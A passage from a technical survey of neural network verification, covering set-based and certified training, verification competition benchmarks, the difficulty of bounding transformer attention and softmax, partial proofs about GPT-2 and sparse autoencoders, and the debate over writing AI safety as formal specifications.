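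Set-based training comes from the team behind CORA. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, pass a zonotope through the network at each training step. Unlike interval training, the method computes a loss for the whole set of possible outputs, combining an ordinary loss for accuracy with a term for robustness. A zonotope's volume is expensive to compute, so Koller and colleagues measure its size by the F-radius:

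F-radius = (1/n) × √(sum of the squares of all coefficients),

where n is the number of outputs. The earlier zonotope for the example network was y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2. Its coefficients are 1, ½ and ½, so the F-radius is √1.5, or about 1.22. Training can reduce this value by shrinking the coefficients, which makes the set of possible outputs smaller. The aim is a network that a verifier can handle in polynomial time, without splitting.

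Ladner and colleagues list the result of each problem but do not give the training method. There are 60 properties for 180 problems, however, and the results follow a regular cycle of three, so each property was apparently put to three networks in turn. Grouping the results by position in the cycle, and counting an answer from any tool, gives the following:

| Images | First network | Second network | Third network |
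|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 18 refuted, 2 undecided | 1 refuted, 19 undecided | 20 proved |
| Next 20 | 20 refuted | 20 refuted | 20 refuted |
| Last 20 | 19 refuted, 1 undecided | 18 refuted, 2 undecided | 6 proved, 11 refuted, 3 undecided |

All 26 proofs are for networks in the third position. On the first 20 images, the three networks had the same architecture, images and permitted changes, but the share of properties proved went from none to all. For the network with all 20 proved, SuperSimple proved 19 without splitting. Training mattered far more here than the choice of verifier, since the four best tools differed by only two problems across the whole benchmark.

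The first network almost certainly had standard training, because attacks refuted nearly all of its properties. The benchmark's description lists the methods in the order standard, interval and set-based. If the networks follow that order, the third is the set-based one. But interval training usually produces networks that are easy to bound, and for 19 of the second network's first 20 problems, no tool could reach an answer. These results are not good evidence that set-based training is better than interval training.

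The comparison is also limited to 20 images per dataset and one training run per network. On the middle group of images, no training method produced a network with a provable property. Ladner and colleagues do not report the networks' accuracy, so the benchmark shows how much training can help with proofs but not how it affects accuracy.

### Certified training does not make every proof easy

Kaulen also proposed a 2026 benchmark of networks that are still hard to verify after certified training. He trained six seven-layer convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with an interval loss. α,β-CROWN then ran on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

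| Dataset and pixel change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

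At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but it may be more robust. If all its undecided images were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower network. The 2,994 undecided cases alone took about 35 days of computing time.

Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for progress in certified training. The figures support this for small pixel changes on CIFAR-10 but not for changes of 8/255, where only 1.3% of cases are undecided. Cases at 8/255 are probably easier to decide because training for a larger change tightens the networks' bounds more, and because more of the properties are false.

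For the competition, Kaulen chose ten problems of varying difficulty for each network. Four had taken α,β-CROWN less than 100 seconds, three between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three had timed out.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |

No tool settled 21 of the 60 problems, which is unsurprising because α,β-CROWN had already failed on 18 of them with a longer time limit. The benchmark is useful for measuring future progress, but α,β-CROWN left 37% of its problems undecided, compared with 5% on the full test sets.

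### How the choice of problems affects the results

Several other benchmarks also use filtered problems. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images for which plain CROWN could prove robustness, and include a small share with known counterexamples. The vision transformer benchmark excludes both images that were easy to prove robust and images that an attack could break. A verifier would therefore probably settle a larger share of randomly chosen images than the competition results suggest.

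Other choices make the problems easier. The vision transformers have fewer layers and attention heads than usual, and their developers switched to a type of normalisation that is easier to verify. Lin and colleagues adapted the NN4Sys networks to suit existing tools. The competition therefore measures how well verifiers handle networks that someone has already judged feasible to verify.

Many of the networks were also trained with robustness or verification in mind. Training used CROWN for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, a form of certified training for LSNC-ReLU, and attacks within the boxes to be verified for the safeNLP classifiers. When a tool proves a property of such a network without changing it, the success is due partly to the training and partly to the tool. The competition therefore cannot show how well verifiers would do on networks trained only for accuracy.

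α,β-CROWN's win does not seem to depend on the seven of the 24 benchmarks that its own team proposed. It received the full 100 points on each of the other 17, and on its own seven it scored slightly less than Vibecheck, 643.9 against 646.1. Tuning may be a bigger concern, because teams can adjust their settings for each benchmark. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as an aim for future competitions. An engineer with a new network and default settings should expect weaker results.

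### The four approaches compared

The table below combines these results with those from earlier studies. The scales come from different tests and use different units, so they show what each approach has achieved but cannot be used to rank the approaches.

| Approach | What is proved | Precision lost | Largest scale shown | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the deployed model directly | the property of that model, usually in exact arithmetic | little if splitting finishes; otherwise the answer is "unknown" | VGG16, with 138 million parameters, for 18 selected properties | none |
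| Sound abstraction | the property of a smaller network, which carries over to the original | merging neurons allows outputs that the original cannot produce, until refinement removes them | digit classifiers with about 1,500 hidden neurons | none |
| Cutting into parts | the property of the deployed model | links between values are lost at each cut, and the method cannot refute a property | CoVeNN: 110 layers and about a million neurons, with 13 of 20 properties proved | none |
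| Purpose-built or specially trained networks | the property of the new network only | often little, because training tightens the bounds, although some cases stay undecided | image classifiers with 3.8 million parameters; lattice networks with 67 million parameters and two inputs | less than 1 point on digits; about 7 to 20 points on small colour photographs |

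## Whether either approach reaches large language models

A large language model is a transformer, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Verifiers can prove properties of very small transformers and of single layers in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Ladner and Althoff (2026) acknowledge in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to the full GPT-2.

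### Why transformers are hard to bound

A transformer turns each token into an embedding and passes these lists of numbers through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step lets tokens take in information from one another. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores a₁, a₂ and so on into positive weights that add up to 1:

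weight of token j = exp(aⱼ) / (sum of exp(aᵢ) over all tokens i).

The output is the average of the values, using these weights.

Attention scores are hard to bound because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. Suppose a query is q = 1 + x and a key is k = 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 − x², which never exceeds 1. But q and k each range from 0 to 2, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 4. Linear bounds give a tighter result. On this range the product is at most 2q and at most 2k, so it is at most their average, q + k = 2, which is still twice the true maximum.

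Softmax adds to the error. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each weight can lie anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens carry the value 10, the output is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. But a verifier that bounds each weight separately allows any output from 2.4 to 17.6.

Many transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their spread. Batch normalisation divides by a constant, so a verification tool can fold it into the preceding layer. Layer normalisation recomputes the spread for each input, and when the spread is small, a small change in the values has a large effect on the output. For example, it turns (5.1, 4.9) into (1, −1) and (4.9, 5.1) into (−1, 1).

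Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change in a pixel's brightness. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a complete definition of robustness for such discrete inputs as an open problem. Trying every input is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Researchers therefore allow either small changes to the embeddings, which may not correspond to any text, or substitutions from a fixed list of synonyms for each word. Long answers are even harder to verify, because a language model generates one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Verifying a property of a 500-token answer therefore means reasoning about 500 consecutive runs of the model.

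### The competition's transformers and sentence classifiers

The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while the smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million. One has two layers and splits each image into four patches, which serve as tokens, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, which removes one of the difficulties above. They classify only 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly.

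The properties allow every pixel to change by 1/255. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. ACT's 200 reported proofs still need independent confirmation. The developers trained both networks on attacked images and added a small interval loss for one of them, so the results depend partly on training for robustness.

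The safeNLP benchmark is closer in subject to language models, but its proofs cover only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, the transformer that supplies the classifier's inputs. The language model Vicuna wrote some of the rewordings that define the boxes of embeddings, so the proofs rely on those rewordings keeping the original meaning.

The benchmark's developers suggest using verified classifiers to filter the inputs of larger systems. One of their datasets concerns medical chatbots that might give harmful advice. A proof about such a filter would not cover what the chatbot does with the messages that pass.

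### Proofs about parts of GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies what happens inside a language model instead of what it outputs. One property it covers is that an attention head, one of several attention steps that run in parallel, keeps giving its highest weight to the same token when each number in the embeddings changes by up to ε.

Their method stores products as polynomials, so in the example above it would keep 1 − x² and find the true maximum. It also uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights of three tokens lie between 0.45 and 0.65, between 0.2 and 0.5, and between 0.15 and 0.3. Taken separately, these ranges allow the second weight to exceed the first. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.6, so the second is at most 0.4 and the first token always has the highest weight.

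Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences containing a repeated name. With ε = 0.0005, they proved one head's attention stable on all 60 sentences, but the other's on only one. With ε = 0.002, they could not prove stability for either head. By their calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7% as large as the smallest step from one token to another, so the proofs do not cover replacing even a single word.

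For deeper layers, and for a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. In practice, the allowance is an estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of up to 2. Samples can miss the largest error, so results that use this estimate are strong evidence rather than proofs, although Zhang and colleagues describe all their results as sound. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests. A guaranteed limit on the error exists but is much looser.

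Ladner and Althoff study the networks that researchers use to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the values in one layer from a small number of active features, each with a label that people can read. A safety auditor might look for a feature labelled "pathogen", for example. The labels are informative only if the reconstruction is close to the original, so the property is

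for all h in H: ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ,

where H is a set of possible values in that layer. To allow for synonyms, they take the embeddings of all the synonyms of a word and include every point between them.

The verifier searches for the smallest error bound δ it can prove, while an attack searches for the largest actual error. For the sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-2's layer 1, Ladner and Althoff proved a typical δ below 1. Both the proven bounds and the errors found by attacks were larger in later layers, so loose bounds were not the only cause of the increase. Retraining the SAE at layer 6 with set-based training reduced the proven bound by about 90%. This combines the two approaches because it leaves the language model unchanged but makes the SAE that interprets it easier to verify.

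Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

These proofs also may not cover every allowed sentence, because Ladner and Althoff built H from sampled runs of the earlier layers, and it may leave out values that an allowed sentence can produce. To close this gap, they propose a chain of boxes like CoVeNN's, in which each block's outputs must fit inside the box assumed for the next block. At layer 6, the box they used was about five times too small. One remedy they suggest is to retrain parts of the language model to be more robust, which would change the deployed model.

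Work on tighter bounds is moving quickly. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises over softmax exactly, and in September 2026 NeuralSAT's developers proposed ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models.

### Choosing an architecture other than attention

A developer could also avoid attention. Some sequence models instead read one token at a time and update a fixed set of stored numbers. In the simplest version of the S4D and Mamba designs, each number h changes separately:

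new h = a·h + contribution of the current token, with a between 0 and 1.

Intervals are exact for this update. If h has an uncertainty of 0.1 and a is 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.09 after one step and about 0.035 after ten. Older designs such as the GRU and LSTM mix all the stored numbers at every step, so interval errors can build up.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured how large a change to one token a verifier could tolerate at increasing distances from the prediction. With intervals, the tolerated change for the Mamba and S4D-type models in the median document was at least a tenth as large at 1,024 tokens as at one token. For the GRU and the LSTM, it fell sharply. Zonotopes, which are more precise but much slower, met the same one-tenth standard on none of the GRU documents and 24% of the LSTM documents. The choice of architecture can therefore matter more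 than the precision of the verifier, at least for this kind of robustness.

### Proofs built from an explanation of the network

A person who understands how a network works can sometimes write a much shorter proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The property to be proved is a lower bound on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, not just those near one input.

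The network gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the numbers it attends to. For the input (40, 38, 38, 38), 40 therefore gets about 80% of the attention, and the network outputs 40.

With the explanation, a proof doesn't have to try every input. One proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and shows that success on these implies success on many others. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. The table gives averages over 151 trained networks, whose true accuracy averages 99.92%.

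| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second but loses another 25 points. The explanation is not exact, and the network's weights contain small leftover parts that look like noise. If nobody knows how these parts combine, a proof has to assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a key challenge, and it would probably be much worse in a model with dozens of layers.

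*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two later papers that use the method and recommends it for judging explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) takes a theoretical approach, relating types of transformer to well-understood models of computation to predict what each type can and cannot do.

### Whether safety can be written as a specification

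A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. Engineers could write one for the aircraft networks using distances, angles and speeds, but it is much harder to write "never helps anyone build a weapon" as a condition on a language model's inputs and outputs.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a way around this. Its framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The proof about the car on a windy road has the same structure, with staying on the road as its specification.

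Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), reply that nobody can model the world accurately enough to rule out the harms that matter most. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would have to model its effects on the human body. Harm also depends on context. The same answer about a toxin could help a doctor or a poisoner, so no condition on the text alone can distinguish the two uses.

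Supporters can answer that a specification does not have to cover every harm to be useful, and that a world model can allow for what people do not know, much as an over-approximation does. They can also apply the proof to a plan or program that the AI system produces, instead of to its weights. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) take a similar position for vehicles and robots in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They accept that verifying large models directly faces severe problems of scale and specification. They recommend proving properties of the parts that engineers can specify, and using a monitor that hands control to a verified safe controller when something goes wrong.

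This answer is convincing for a robot, which has a limited set of actions and a safe fallback, but much weaker for a general-purpose assistant whose only output is text. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) concerns a weaker guarantee, a limit on the probability of unsafe output, but someone still has to define which outputs are unsafe.

### Proofs that language models write

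Language models can also write proofs about ordinary software, whose intended behaviour people can often specify. These proofs do not establish anything about the weights of the model that wrote them.

Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense when asked for a proof, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. People still have to make sure that the proved statement is the one they wanted.

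The same skill could make network verification more reliable. Ladner and Althoff used AI to write their proofs in a form the proof checker Lean can confirm, and similar work on a verifier's code could rule out bugs like the one in auto_LiRPA. Such work would not tighten the verifier's bounds on a transformer.
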